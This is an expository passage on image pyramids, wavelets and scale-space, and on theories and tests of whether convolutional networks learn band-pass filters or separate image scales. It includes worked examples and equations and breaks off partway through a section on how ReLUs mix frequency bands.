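# Multi-scale representations in convolutional vision networks and how researchers probe them

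## Image pyramids, wavelets and what it would mean for a network to have one

A multi-resolution representation describes an image as a set of layers, each holding the detail at one scale. One layer might hold broad patches of light and dark, another the outlines of objects, and a third fine textures such as fur, bark and print. Engineers and mathematicians developed most of the standard versions, known as image pyramids, wavelets and scale-space filters, in the 1980s and early 1990s. A convolutional network is a program that classifies or otherwise processes images by passing them through a long series of small filters learned from examples. Nobody tells the network to divide its input by scale, but, as in a pyramid, its filters slide over the image and its layers usually shrink the image step by step. Researchers have therefore asked whether training leads it to something like the classical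 decompositions. Answering that requires knowing what those decompositions are and (the harder part) what it would mean for a network to contain one.

### Spatial frequency, and how much of it natural images contain

Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness varies across an image, measured in cycles per image or per pixel. Low frequencies carry coarse structure and high frequencies carry fine detail. The highest frequency a pixel grid can hold is half a cycle per pixel, where pixels alternate between light and dark. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so 8 to 16 cycles per image is one octave and 16 to 32 is the next, even though the second range is twice as wide.

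A filter keeps some frequencies and weakens others, and three weights are enough to show the main types. A three-weight filter replaces each pixel in a row with a weighted sum of its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour.

- Weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) give a local average. A constant row passes through unchanged and the alternating pattern vanishes, so the filter is low-pass.
- Weights (−1/4, 1/2, −1/4) do the reverse. The filter is high-pass.
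- Weights (−1/2, 0, 1/2) send both the constant row and the alternating row to zero, and respond most strongly to a wave that repeats every four pixels. This filter is band-pass: it keeps a middle range of frequencies and weakens those below and above it.

Photographs of the natural world do not spread their power evenly over these frequencies. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, took six pictures of scenes in England and Greece, with no buildings or roads in them, and found that amplitude fell roughly as $1/f$, which means that power (amplitude squared) fell as $1/f^2$. So doubling the frequency cuts the power at that frequency to a quarter. The number of distinct waves in an octave grows as $f^2$, though, and the two effects cancel:

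$$\int_{f}^{2f} \frac{k}{u^2}\, 2\pi u \, du = 2\pi k \ln 2,$$

which does not depend on $f$. Every octave holds about the same energy. Field pointed out that this is what one would expect if the statistics of scenes did not change with viewing distance, and also that some scenes (a field of grass, the night sky) break the rule.

Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, tested the idea on 70 photographs of woods in New Jersey. Power fell with an exponent of 1.81 over about 2.5 orders of magnitude in frequency. Their explanation is that a wood has objects at all distances, so no particular angular size should stand out. For ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs on which many vision networks train, *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a steeper exponent of 2.46, fitted between 2% and 25% of the maximum frequency. At that slope, each octave holds about 27% less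 energy than the one below it.

The exponent therefore depends on the collection, but power falls steeply with frequency in all of them, which affects how to interpret almost any experiment that splits images into frequency bands. Bands of equal width in cycles hold very unequal amounts of energy, with nearly all of it in the lowest band. White noise has equal power at every frequency, so three quarters of its power within any disc of frequencies lies in the top octave. A network shown noise is thus responding to a very different mixture of scales than when it is shown photographs.

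### The Gaussian and Laplacian pyramids

In *The Laplacian Pyramid as a Compact Image Code*, Burt and Adelson (1983) proposed compressing an image by predicting it from a blurred, shrunken copy of itself and storing only the errors. Neighbouring pixels are mostly alike, so storing each one in full wastes space.

The pyramid uses two operations, REDUCE and EXPAND. REDUCE blurs the image with a five-by-five grid of weights and keeps every second pixel in each direction. Along one axis the weights can be (0.05, 0.25, 0.4, 0.25, 0.05), which approximates a Gaussian. EXPAND enlarges a small image by interpolating between its pixels. Repeating REDUCE produces the Gaussian pyramid, a sequence of low-pass copies $g_0, g_1, g_2, \dots$, each with about a quarter of the pixels of the one before. The weights stay the same while the grid gets coarser, so the patch of the original image that feeds a single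 pixel roughly doubles in width at each level, from 5 pixels to 13 to 29.

The Laplacian pyramid keeps what each REDUCE step lost,

$$L_l = g_l - \mathrm{EXPAND}(g_{l+1}),$$

together with the last, smallest blurred copy. Each $L_l$ is a difference between two blurs of different widths, which makes it a band-pass copy of the image, centred one octave below its predecessor. Expanding the smallest copy and adding the differences back, level by level, recovers the image exactly. This works however crude the blur is, since any mistake in the prediction is sitting in the stored difference.

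The levels together hold $1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + \dots = 4/3$ as many numbers as the image has pixels, so the pyramid is redundant by a third. It can still compress the image because most of the numbers are close to zero and need few bits. Burt and Adelson coded one test picture at 1.58 bits per pixel, down from 8, with a mean square error of 0.88%.

A year later, in *Pyramid methods in image processing*, Adelson, Anderson and colleagues (1984) made an argument about computation that applies directly to networks. To find a pattern that may appear at any size, one can enlarge the pattern by a factor $s$ and search the full image, or keep the pattern small and search a copy of the image shrunk by $s$. Both methods give the same answer if the shrinking preserves the details that matter, but enlarging the pattern takes $s^4$ times as much arithmetic. A small filter on a coarse grid can therefore replace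 a large filter on a fine grid and use much less arithmetic.

### Wavelets, and one signal taken apart by hand

Mallat (1989), in *A Theory for Multiresolution Signal Decomposition*, disliked the redundancy, and for a reason other than storage. The levels of a Laplacian pyramid are correlated. When two levels resemble each other, it is hard to know whether the image really has similar structure at both scales or whether the pyramid has recorded the same thing twice. (The same doubt hangs over any comparison between two layers of a network.)

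His alternative uses orthogonal wavelets. A wavelet is a small localised wave, and shifted and stretched copies of it split a signal by position and scale. "Orthogonal" means that multiplying any two of the copies together and summing gives zero, so no copy repeats any part of what another records. In practice the computation needs only a low-pass filter $H$ and a matching high-pass filter $G$. Run both over the signal, keep every second output of each, and then repeat on the low-pass half alone. The low-pass filter must satisfy

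$$|H(\omega)|^2 + |H(\omega+\pi)|^2 = 1,$$

where $\omega$ is frequency in radians per sample and the second term is the power that $G$ passes. Between them the two filters account for all the power at each frequency, once. On an image, each round yields one blurred quarter-size copy and three quarter-size detail images, for horizontal edges, vertical edges and corners. The total count of numbers equals the count of pixels.

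Mallat credits Grossmann and Morlet with introducing wavelets, and Meyer with showing that some smooth wavelets give orthogonal bases. Daubechies then found wavelets that are zero outside a short interval and can be made as smooth as needed. The Haar wavelet, the oldest and simplest, is a step from 1 to −1, so its transform is easy to compute by hand.

The signal (9, 7, 3, 5) has pairwise averages of 8 and 4, and half the difference within each pair is (9 − 7)/2 = 1 and (3 − 5)/2 = −1. Repeating the step on 8 and 4 gives an average of 6 and a half-difference of (8 − 4)/2 = 2. The Haar description of the signal is **6, 2, 1, −1**, which lists the overall level, one coarse detail and two fine ones. Reversing the steps rebuilds the signal, since 6 ± 2 gives 8 and 4, then 8 ± 1 gives 9 and 7, and 4 ± (−1) gives 3 and 5.

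We can build a simple Laplacian pyramid for the same signal, (9, 7, 3, 5), by averaging its pairs to get (8, 4), repeating each value to get (8, 8, 4, 4), and subtracting the result from the original, which leaves (1, −1, −1, 1). Averaging (8, 4) gives 6, and subtracting (6, 6) from (8, 4) leaves (2, −2). The pyramid stores **(1, −1, −1, 1)**, **(2, −2)** and **6**, which is seven numbers for a signal of four. Adding (6, 6) to (2, −2) recovers (8, 4), and adding (8, 8, 4, 4) to (1, −1, −1, 1) recovers the original signal. In one dimension, the number of stored values approaches twice the signal length for long signals, as Mallat notes, compared with 4/3 the number of pixels for images.

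The redundancy is easy to see here because each pair of residuals is a number and its negative. Keeping only the first of each pair leaves 1, −1, 2 and 6, which are the Haar coefficients. Burt and Adelson's smoother weights make the duplication less obvious, but the extra numbers remain.

This economy makes the transform sensitive to small shifts in the signal. Moving every value one place to the right, with the last wrapping round to the front, gives (5, 9, 7, 3), whose Haar numbers are 6, 1, −2 and 2. If energy is the sum of squares that each band contributes to the signal, the shift lowers the coarse detail's energy from 16 to 4 and raises the fine detail's from 4 to 16. The pattern has only moved by one pixel, but most of its detail energy has changed bands. Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992), in *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, identified this as a major drawback of orthogonal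 wavelets in general, and found similar instability when the image changes size or rotates. The cause is aliasing. Keeping every second sample of a signal that still contains high frequencies turns them into false low ones.

### Orientation, and scale as a continuous quantity

Laplacian pyramids ignore orientation and orthogonal wavelets treat it rather stiffly, favouring the horizontal and vertical. Gabor filters are the usual tool for anything finer. A Gabor filter is a wave under a Gaussian envelope; in Field's notation, for a vertical one,

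$$g(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\,\Delta W^2} - \frac{y^2}{2\,\Delta L^2}\right)\cos(2\pi f x + \varphi).$$

The frequency $f$ sets the scale, $\Delta W$ and $\Delta L$ set the width and length of the patch, and $\varphi$ sets where the bright and dark stripes fall. Researchers had already used these functions to describe simple cells in the visual cortex, and people usually mean striped, Gabor-like patches when they say that a network's first layer "looks like" early vision. A set of Gabor filters is not orthogonal and is not as easy to invert as a Fourier transform, and its redundancy depends on how densely the filters are spaced. Field compared filters of different bandwidths on his six photographs and found that bandwidths between half an octave and one and a half octaves concentrated the most energy in the fewest strong responses, though one picture may be an exception.

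The steerable pyramid of Simoncelli and Freeman (1995), introduced in *The Steerable Pyramid*, splits each octave into $k$ oriented bands. Its filters are rotated copies of one another, and their responses can be combined to compute the response at any other angle exactly. In the simplest case, the filters are a horizontal and a vertical derivative. The derivative in direction $\theta$ is then $\cos\theta$ times the first plus $\sin\theta$ times the second. Before each subsampling step, the low-pass filter removes everything above half the highest frequency, so there is essentially no aliasing and a small shift no longer moves energy from one band into another. The pyramid stores $4k/3$ numbers per pixel, or more than five for four orientations.

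Pyramids move in jumps of an octave. Gaussian scale-space makes scale continuous. Witkin (1983), in *Scale-Space Filtering*, proposed blurring a signal with Gaussians over a whole continuum of widths and following its features from one width to the next, on the view that features which persist over large changes of scale deserve more trust. Why Gaussians? In 1984 Jan Koenderink started from the requirement that blurring should only ever destroy structure and never create new detail. Together with the assumption that all positions and scales get the same treatment, this forces the family of blurred images $L(x,y;t)$ to obey the diffusion equation

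$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t} = \frac{1}{2}\nabla^2 L,$$

where $t$ is the variance of the blur. Gaussian blurring is how that equation acts on an image, as if brightness were heat spreading through a plate. Japanese work had got there in the 1960s, according to *Linear Diffusion*, though researchers in the West learned of it only in the 1990s.

The equation also explains why Burt and Adelson's pyramid is called Laplacian. The difference between two slightly different blurs is approximately $\partial L/\partial t$ times a small step, which by the equation is proportional to the Laplacian $\nabla^2$, a sum of second derivatives, of the blurred image. Derivatives of Gaussians are band-pass filters, and the frequency they pass most strongly falls as the Gaussian widens. A scale-space keeps a full-size image for every width computed, so it is by far the most redundant of these representations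 and is useful for analysis rather than storage.

### The parts of a convolutional network

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of two-dimensional maps and puts out another stack. The maps are called channels; a colour photograph enters with three. For each pair of an input channel $c'$ and an output channel $c$ the layer has a kernel, a small grid of learned weights $w_{c,c'}$, often three by three. The output is

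$$y_c(i,j) = \sigma\Big(b_c + \sum_{c'}\sum_{m,n} w_{c,c'}(m,n)\; x_{c'}(si+m,\; sj+n)\Big),$$

where $b_c$ is a learned constant and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, commonly one that sets negative values to zero. The integer $s$ is the stride. With $s = 2$ the kernel moves two pixels at a time and the output map is half as wide and half as high.

With one input and one output channel, a stride of 2, Burt and Adelson's fixed weights, and no $\sigma$ or $b_c$, this layer is identical to REDUCE. One round of the Haar transform is likewise a layer with two kernels, (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2), and a stride of 2. A convolutional network can therefore contain a classical decomposition exactly, but ordinary architectures don't require it. The next layer can mix the average and detail channels, whereas a wavelet transform would leave the detail channel unchanged.

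Pooling is the other common way to shrink a map. It replaces each small window with its average or its maximum. For example, on (9, 7, 3, 5), average pooling in pairs gives (8, 4) and max pooling gives (9, 5). A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect it. Striding and pooling make receptive fields grow quickly because each later kernel is applied to a coarser grid. In three successive layers of three-wide kernels with a stride of 2, the receptive fields are 3, 7 and 15 pixels across.

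A residual connection adds the input of one or a few layers to their output, so those layers only have to learn a correction. It also lets information, including fine detail, bypass those layers unaltered. The term "residual" here has little to do with the residuals of a Laplacian pyramid.

A depthwise-separable convolution first filters each channel with its own spatial kernel, then mixes the channels at each position. With 64 channels in and out and three-by-three kernels, this takes 4,672 weights instead of 36,864. It also makes the kernels much easier to study. Each kernel filters a single map, so its frequency response can be interpreted on its own, whereas an ordinary layer sums the results of 64 kernels to produce each output channel, and any of them may cancel another.

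Pyramid researchers were already close to this design in 1984. Adelson and colleagues described a three-stage analysis that convolves each pyramid level with a pattern, applies a nonlinear function to every sample and then averages over local windows. Their example showed two pieces of wood with the grain running in different directions, half covered by a shadow. An ordinary edge detector finds the shadow, while convolving with a gradient filter, squaring the result and averaging finds the join between the two pieces. In modern terms, this is one convolutional layer followed by pooling, with weights chosen by hand. The scattering transform, a network of fixed wavelets, stacks several such stages.

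The nonlinear function deserves some suspicion from anyone who wants to talk about bands inside a network. Every decomposition described so far is linear: a wave that goes in at one frequency comes out at that frequency or not at all, aliasing aside. Squaring a wave gives

$$\cos^2(2\pi f x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(4\pi f x),$$

a constant plus a wave one octave higher. Setting negative values to zero spreads power over even more frequencies. After a few layers, "the frequency of this activation map" and "the image frequency that caused this activation" can be quite different things.

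### Three claims that are easy to run together

When someone says that a network has learned a pyramid or a wavelet transform, they could mean any of the following.

1. **The kernel claim.** Individual kernels are band-pass.
2. **The activation claim.** Activations are organised by scale, so that different layers or channels carry different bands of the image.
3. **The dependence claim.** The network's output depends on those bands being kept apart.

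None of these claims implies another. A network can have band-pass kernels and then add all their outputs together in the next layer. Conversely, two channels could hold the image under a narrow blur and a wide blur. Both kernels are low-pass, so the kernel claim is false of them, but the channels are two levels of a Gaussian pyramid, and the next layer can subtract one from the other to get a clean band. A network could also store every band in its own channel while the later layers ignore the arrangement.

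The kernel claim is the easiest to test. One computes each kernel's frequency response and looks for a peak between zero and the highest frequency. A large share of kernels with such a peak supports the claim if it clearly exceeds the share among random kernels of the same size. A population of mostly low-pass or high-pass kernels, or one indistinguishable from random, counts against it. Size matters because a three-by-three kernel has only nine weights and cannot be very selective, however it is trained. The result also depends on which grid the frequencies refer to. The Haar difference (1/2, −1/2) is high-pass on the signal it acts on, but when it is applied to pair averages, as in the second round of the worked example, its combined effect on the original signal is (1/4, 1/4, −1/4, −1/4), which is band-pass. Measuring a kernel deep in a network therefore shows how it filters its input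 maps, but rather little about how it filters the image.

Testing the activation claim requires running images through the network. Channels that respond to only one band would support it, as would layers whose preferred band changes with depth. The version about layers would be weaker if every layer carried every band equally well, and the version about channels would be weaker if every channel responded to all frequencies. Researchers often test whether they can read band content from the activations. *Beyond Compression* (2026), for instance, divides the frequency plane into 12 rings, equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, and uses the fraction of an image's energy in each ring (excluding its mean brightness) as the target.

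A linear readout can succeed even when the network has not separated the bands. Let $a$ and $b$ be the signals in two bands, and suppose one channel holds $a + b$ and another $a - b$. A linear readout recovers both bands perfectly, though neither channel carries one of them alone. Evidence of organisation by scale would have to come from differences between layers or between individual channels. Mallat's concern also applies to similarity scores such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compare a layer's activations with a real pyramid, because adjacent levels of the pyramid are already similar.

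Testing whether a network depends on keeping frequency bands separate requires an intervention that disturbs the separation but preserves the information. One way is to mix channels that carry different bands, with the later weights held fixed, and measure the change in output. Almost any mixing will damage a network whose later weights cannot adjust, so the comparison has to be with equally strong mixing among channels that carry the same band. Much greater harm from mixing across bands would support the dependence claim, while equal harm from both would count against it. Removing a band from the input image and watching accuracy fall shows only that the network uses those frequencies, because accuracy would also fall in a network that scrambled all the bands together at its first layer.

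*Adaptive Resolution Residual Networks* (Demeule, Sandhu and Berseth, 2024) describes a network built as a Laplacian pyramid, which makes it a useful reference case because its structure is known in advance. Each stage blurs its current signal, subtracts the blurred copy and passes only the difference through a block of ordinary layers. It then smooths the block's output, adds it to the blurred copy and passes the sum to the next, coarser stage. If the blurring filters cut off perfectly sharply, the fine differences for a low-resolution image are exactly zero, so one can skip the fine blocks and get exactly the same output. Gaussian filters do not cut off this sharply, and the network has to learn to tolerate the resulting error. The network's computation depends on the separation of bands by design, but its later blocks still do not receive pure bands of the original image, because each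 stage adds its block's output to the signal that coarser stages go on to divide. A network that learned something pyramid-like in training would presumably separate the bands much less cleanly.

Ordinary networks also have some multi-scale structure before training. Striding and pooling make receptive fields grow and maps shrink with depth, whatever the weights are, so a researcher who finds "coarser" responses in deeper layers may only be seeing the effect of the architecture. Smaller maps do not necessarily lose fine detail, however. A map at half resolution has a quarter of the positions, but a layer with four times as many channels can keep every pixel by moving the pixels of each two-by-two block into four separate channels. Whether such a layer keeps the detail depends on its weights. To credit training with any of the three properties, a researcher has to find more of it in the trained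 network than in an untrained copy of the same architecture.

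## Theoretical reasons to expect band-pass filters and separated scales

Trained convolutional networks often have striped, Gabor-like kernels in their first layer, and theorists disagree about why. Some attribute the stripes to convolution itself, some to the statistics of photographs, and some to the need to recognise an object after it has moved or bent slightly. These explanations make different predictions about networks trained on unusual data. Most concern only the kernels, and only the explanation based on movement and bending gives a reason to keep scales separate inside the network.

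### The argument from convolution

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, argue from the architecture alone. Take a wave $e^{iux} = \cos ux + i \sin ux$ and convolve it with any kernel $h$:

$$\int e^{iu(x-a)}\, h(a)\, da = e^{iux} \int e^{-iua}\, h(a)\, da .$$

Convolving a wave of frequency $u$ with a kernel $h$ gives the same wave multiplied by a number that depends only on $u$ and $h$. This number is the kernel's frequency response at $u$. An eigenfunction of an operation is a function that the operation only rescales, so waves are the eigenfunctions of convolution. The same holds in two dimensions for waves in any direction.

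A wave fills the whole image but a kernel covers only a few pixels, so Hadji and Wildes multiply the wave by a window $w(x)$ that falls away from its centre. The product, $w(x)\,e^{iu_c x}$, has the window's frequency response, shifted to peak at $u_c$. It passes frequencies near $u_c$, weakens the rest, and keeps the wave's direction, which makes it an oriented band-pass filter. If the window is Gaussian, it is a Gabor filter.

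Hadji and Wildes then argue that as a network sees more data, training drives it to span as much of its input as it can. Windowed waves can span any input locally, so training should produce them. Because the argument doesn't depend on the particular images or learning algorithm, it predicts oriented band-pass kernels in every convolutional layer, for any training data (noise included) and any learning rule that drives a network to span its input. They report that Gabor-like functions fit closely at every layer of three standard networks.

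The derivation is correct, but the conclusion about training does not follow from it. Waves are eigenfunctions of convolution with any kernel, including the local average (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and a kernel of random numbers. The identity shows which inputs keep their shape under convolution, but it does not constrain the choice of kernel.

Spanning all three-weight kernels does not determine which set a network should learn either. The low-pass, high-pass and band-pass kernels from the previous section, (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), (−1/4, 1/2, −1/4) and (−1/2, 0, 1/2), together span them. But so do (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which only shift the row and pass all frequencies equally, and so, almost certainly, would three random kernels. If the network is linear, its next layer can turn any of these sets into any other without loss. Something else has to favor one set, such as a nonlinear function,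 a penalty on large weights or the starting point of training. A classifier also gains nothing from spanning its input, since it may discard whatever does not help predict the labels.

The little evidence on learning rules counts against the prediction. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares first-layer kernels trained by backpropagation and by three other learning rules on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny labelled photographs. Each kernel's score is the peak of its spectrum divided by the mean, which is high for a kernel tuned to one frequency. Backpropagation kernels averaged 1.99, kernels from the other rules between 1.73 and 1.82, and untrained random kernels 1.73, with standard deviations of around 0.4 to 0.5. CIFAR-10 is a narrow test, but the prediction was supposed to hold for any data.

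Networks don't seem to need such kernels either. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) froze the first layer of deep networks at random values and trained the rest on CIFAR-10. Performance hardly changed, presumably because later layers compensated.

### Arguments from the statistics of photographs

The older explanation starts from the images. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of small patterns $\varphi_i$ such that a weighted sum of just a few of them would reproduce any piece of a photograph. This is sparse coding, and it amounts to minimising

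$$\sum_{x}\Big[I(x) - \sum_i a_i\, \varphi_i(x)\Big]^2 + \beta \sum_i S(a_i),$$

where $I$ is the piece of image, the $a_i$ are the weights, and the penalty $S$ is lower for one large weight than for several moderate ones of the same total energy. On natural scenes the best patterns turned out to be localised, oriented and band-pass. Photographs are full of edges, and a few Gabor-like patterns describe a piece of edge well.

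Edges depend on the relative phases of the waves that make up an image, which the power spectrum does not record. Gaussian noise can have the same power spectrum as a photograph but contain no edges. Once the noise is whitened, so that its variance is equal in every direction of pixel space, no set of orthogonal axes describes it more sparsely than any other. The sparse-coding account therefore predicts that networks trained on Gaussian noise will not learn oriented, localised kernels, whatever the noise's spectrum.

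*Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) offers some support by studying fully connected networks, in which each unit has its own weight for every pixel and nothing in the architecture favours local patterns. When trained to classify synthetic inputs with non-Gaussian local structure, these networks developed localised receptive fields that tiled the input, so data can produce locality without convolution. However, a localised field need not be band-pass, and the loss of an ordinary classifier has no sparsity term.

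Chowers and Weiss need much less from the images, only the energy in each direction of patch space. They describe a first layer by its energy profile,

$$e_i = \sqrt{\frac{(w_1 \cdot u_i)^2 + \dots + (w_K \cdot u_i)^2}{K}}\,,$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_K$ are the kernels and the $u_i$ are the principal components of the training patches, the uncorrelated directions in which patches vary. For photographs these components are close to waves, so the profile is roughly the layer's total sensitivity to each frequency.

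They then solve a simple case in which one layer of kernels, with no nonlinearity, is averaged over all positions and trained by gradient descent on squared error from small initial weights. Training reduces to a scalar recursion for each component. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the weight has covered a fraction $1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t$ of the distance to its final value, where $\lambda_i^2$ is the average energy of the patches in that component.

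The final value depends on the labels. Chowers and Weiss assume that labels do not correlate with any single component, which measurements on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet bear out. In a finite dataset a small chance correlation remains, proportional to $\lambda_i$. Dividing it by the energy $\lambda_i^2$ gives a final weight proportional to $1/\lambda_i$, and therefore

$$e_i \propto \frac{\left|1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t\right|}{\lambda_i}.$$

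Suppose there are four components an octave apart, with amplitudes falling as $1/f$, and a step size of 0.5.

| | Coarsest | | | Finest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude $\lambda_i$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Sensitivity after 1 step | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| After 20 steps | 1.00 | 1.86 | 1.88 | 1.16 |
| In the limit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

In the limit of many steps, the layer's sensitivity to each frequency is inversely proportional to that frequency's amplitude. Every frequency then leaves the layer with equal strength, and responses at different positions become uncorrelated, which is called whitening. After twenty steps, the coarse components have reached this state but the finest has not, so sensitivity peaks at intermediate frequencies. On this account, the band-pass shape comes from stopping before whitening is complete.

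The formula matches real networks rather well, considering how much it leaves out. With $t$ chosen to fit, its correlation with measured profiles was about 0.90 for networks trained on ImageNet and 0.94 for CIFAR-10. Trained first layers also reduced the correlation between outputs ten pixels apart, from more than 0.5 to about 0.2. Chowers and Weiss tested the mechanism more directly with two interventions. Relabelling CIFAR-10 by each image's energy in one component, which breaks the assumption about labels, completely changed the learned profile. Amplifying one component in every patch, with the labels unchanged, changed the profile as the formula predicts.

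But an energy profile sums over all the kernels, so rotating the set of kernels (replacing them with suitable mixtures of one another) leaves it unchanged. A layer can therefore whiten its input perfectly with kernels that look like noise. The theory explains why a first layer as a whole favours intermediate frequencies, but it doesn't predict whether individual kernels do.

*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) identifies conditions that do lead to individual waves. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image and different outputs for different images. The network in the paper has one convolutional layer, a squaring step, an average over all positions and a final linear map. Because of the squaring and averaging, its output depends only on the image's power at each frequency. If image statistics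 are the same at every position, those powers are nearly independent of one another. The loss favours outputs that are uncorrelated, equally variable and unaffected by the alterations, and measuring one frequency at a time minimises it. Sinusoidal kernels are therefore optimal, although other optima exist and the path of gradient descent affects which one a network reaches.

In their experiments, 256 kernels of 11 by 11 pixels became sinusoids when trained on photographs, fractal noise or "dead leaves", which are images of overlapping random shapes. This partly supports the conclusion of Hadji and Wildes, but the result also depends on the pooling, the loss and the data. It is also fragile, because the kernels became much more localised under the stronger image alterations that practitioners use, including crops of random size and shape.

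Representation cost theory concerns the whole network instead of its first layer. The representation cost of a function is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a given architecture can compute it. This matters because many training recipes include weight decay, a penalty on exactly that sum. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, start from a linear network with kernels as large as the image. Convolution multiplies each frequency by a number, so with one channel per layer the network's overall weight at a frequency is a product $v = w_1 w_2 \cdots w_L$ over its $L$ layers. The cheapest way to build a given $v$ is to make all the factors equal in size, at a cost of

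$$w_1^2 + \dots + w_L^2 = L\,|v|^{2/L}.$$

As $L$ grows, this penalty depends less on the size of the weights and more on how many frequencies have a nonzero weight. Spreading the same energy over four frequencies instead of one doubles the penalty in a two-layer network and multiplies it by about 3.5 in a ten-layer network. Deep networks trained with weight decay should therefore concentrate on few frequencies.

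Which frequencies survive depends on the images. With one layer and squared error, a weight decay of strength $\mu$ multiplies the unpenalised solution at each frequency by

$$\frac{\lambda_i^2}{\mu + \lambda_i^2}.$$

For $\mu = 1$ and energies of 16, 4, 1 and 1/4, the factors are 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Training suppresses the frequencies that are weak in the data, which in photographs are the high ones.

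Godfrey and colleagues derived predictions that a network's sensitivity follows the frequency spectrum of its training images, and that depth and weight decay each strengthen this effect. They tested the predictions on nonlinear networks by removing low frequencies from the training images. Peak sensitivity mostly moved to the middle frequencies that remained, and in plain convolutional networks, greater depth and stronger weight decay brought sensitivity closer to the spectrum of the data. However, networks trained without low frequencies stayed somewhat sensitive to them. The predictions could also fail in networks with a contrastive loss or residual connections, which is a serious limit because most modern convolutional networks have residual connections.

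Whitening favours weak frequencies and representation cost favours strong ones, but the two are compatible in the one-layer case. If the unpenalised solution is proportional to $1/\lambda_i$, as Chowers and Weiss argue, then multiplying by the weight-decay factor gives $\lambda_i/(\mu+\lambda_i^2)$, which peaks where the energy $\lambda_i^2$ equals $\mu$. Weight decay can therefore produce a middle peak much as early stopping does. Neither theory gives a reason to expect different channels to hold different bands.

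### The argument from small deformations

Stéphane Mallat's argument for separating scales starts from the requirement that shifting or stretching an image slightly should change its representation only slightly. A handwritten 3, for example, is still a 3 after such a change. Let $\tau(u)$ be the distance that a deformation moves the point $u$, and $\Phi$ the representation. Mallat's original paper, *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011), requires in essence that the change in $\Phi$ be at most a constant times $|\nabla\tau|$, the amount of local stretching. A pure shift involves no stretching, so it must leave $\Phi$ unchanged.

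Shifting an image does not change the magnitudes of its Fourier coefficients, one for each whole number of cycles per image, but stretching it does. Enlarging an image by about 1% moves a wave at 10 cycles per image to 9.9, a negligible change, but moves one at 200 cycles to 198, two coefficients away. If each band is one cycle wide, the fine detail of the two images therefore looks unrelated. Bruna and Mallat (2012) explain in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* that wavelets avoid this problem because their bands widen in proportion to frequency. A band from 128 to 256 cycles, for example, contains both the old wave and the new one. Stability to stretching thus favours bands of constant width in octaves, which is how a pyramid divides an image.

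Wavelet responses still move when the image moves. Averaging them over position would remove the movement, but a wavelet's positive and negative parts cancel and the average is zero. A nonlinear step has to come first. Bruna and Mallat require that this step preserve energy, never increase the difference between two signals, and give the same result whether it comes before or after a deformation. Those conditions leave essentially only the modulus, the size of a complex number. The result is the scattering transform. Its outputs after no, one and two wavelet layers are

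$$x \star \phi, \qquad |x \star \psi_a| \star \phi, \qquad \big|\,|x \star \psi_a| \star \psi_b\,\big| \star \phi .$$

Here $\star$ is convolution, $\phi$ is a broad Gaussian average of width $2^J$, and $a$ and $b$ each stand for a scale and an orientation.

The modulus removes the rapid oscillation from $x \star \psi_a$ and leaves the envelope, which varies more slowly and shows where that band is strong. Averaging the envelope loses detail, and the second wavelet recovers some of it by measuring how the envelope varies, for instance how patches of fine fur alternate with smooth areas. Only scales $b$ coarser than $a$ contribute much. On the Caltech-101 photographs, with the average taken over the widest window tested, the one-wavelet outputs held 73% of the energy, the two-wavelet outputs 22% and the three-wavelet outputs under 4%. Adding the second layer also made it easy to separate two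 textures that have the same power spectrum and were indistinguishable with one layer.

With up to $m$ wavelet layers, the transform satisfies

$$\|S(x_\tau) - S(x)\| \le C\, m\, \|x\| \left(2^{-J} \max|\tau| + \max|\nabla\tau|\right),$$

where $x_\tau$ is the deformed image, $C$ is a constant, and a further term is negligible for smooth deformations. Widening the average reduces the effect of movement, while the effect of stretching stays in proportion to the stretching.

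This explanation comes closest to the activation claim because every output of the network has a known path through the scales. It shows what a good representation could be, but not that training would find the wavelets, which Bruna and Mallat fix by hand.

Mallat's stability argument may not even single out wavelets. Wiatowski and Bölcskei's *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction* (2015) extended the theory to networks with learned, random or structured kernels. It proved that features become more invariant to shifts with depth, provided the network pools, and that deformations have a limited effect on them. Both results come from the structure of the network and hold for a very wide range of kernels. However, the deformation bound relies on the signals themselves changing little under deformation, as band-limited functions do. *Deep Convolutional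 Neural Networks on Cartoon Functions* (2016) extends the bound to smooth regions with sharp boundaries, a rough model of natural images. A network may therefore get some of the stability Mallat wanted for realistic pictures without separating scales.

### How ReLUs mix bands

Most convolutional networks use a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, rather than a modulus. In *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) write the ReLU as a multiplication, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = x \cdot m$, where the mask $m$ is 1 wherever $x$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying two signals at each position convolves their spectra. So while a convolutional layer scales each frequency separately, a ReLU convolves the spectrum of its input with the spectrum of the mask, which spreads each frequency's content across other frequencies.

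For a single wave the result is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\cos\theta + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2\theta - \dots$$

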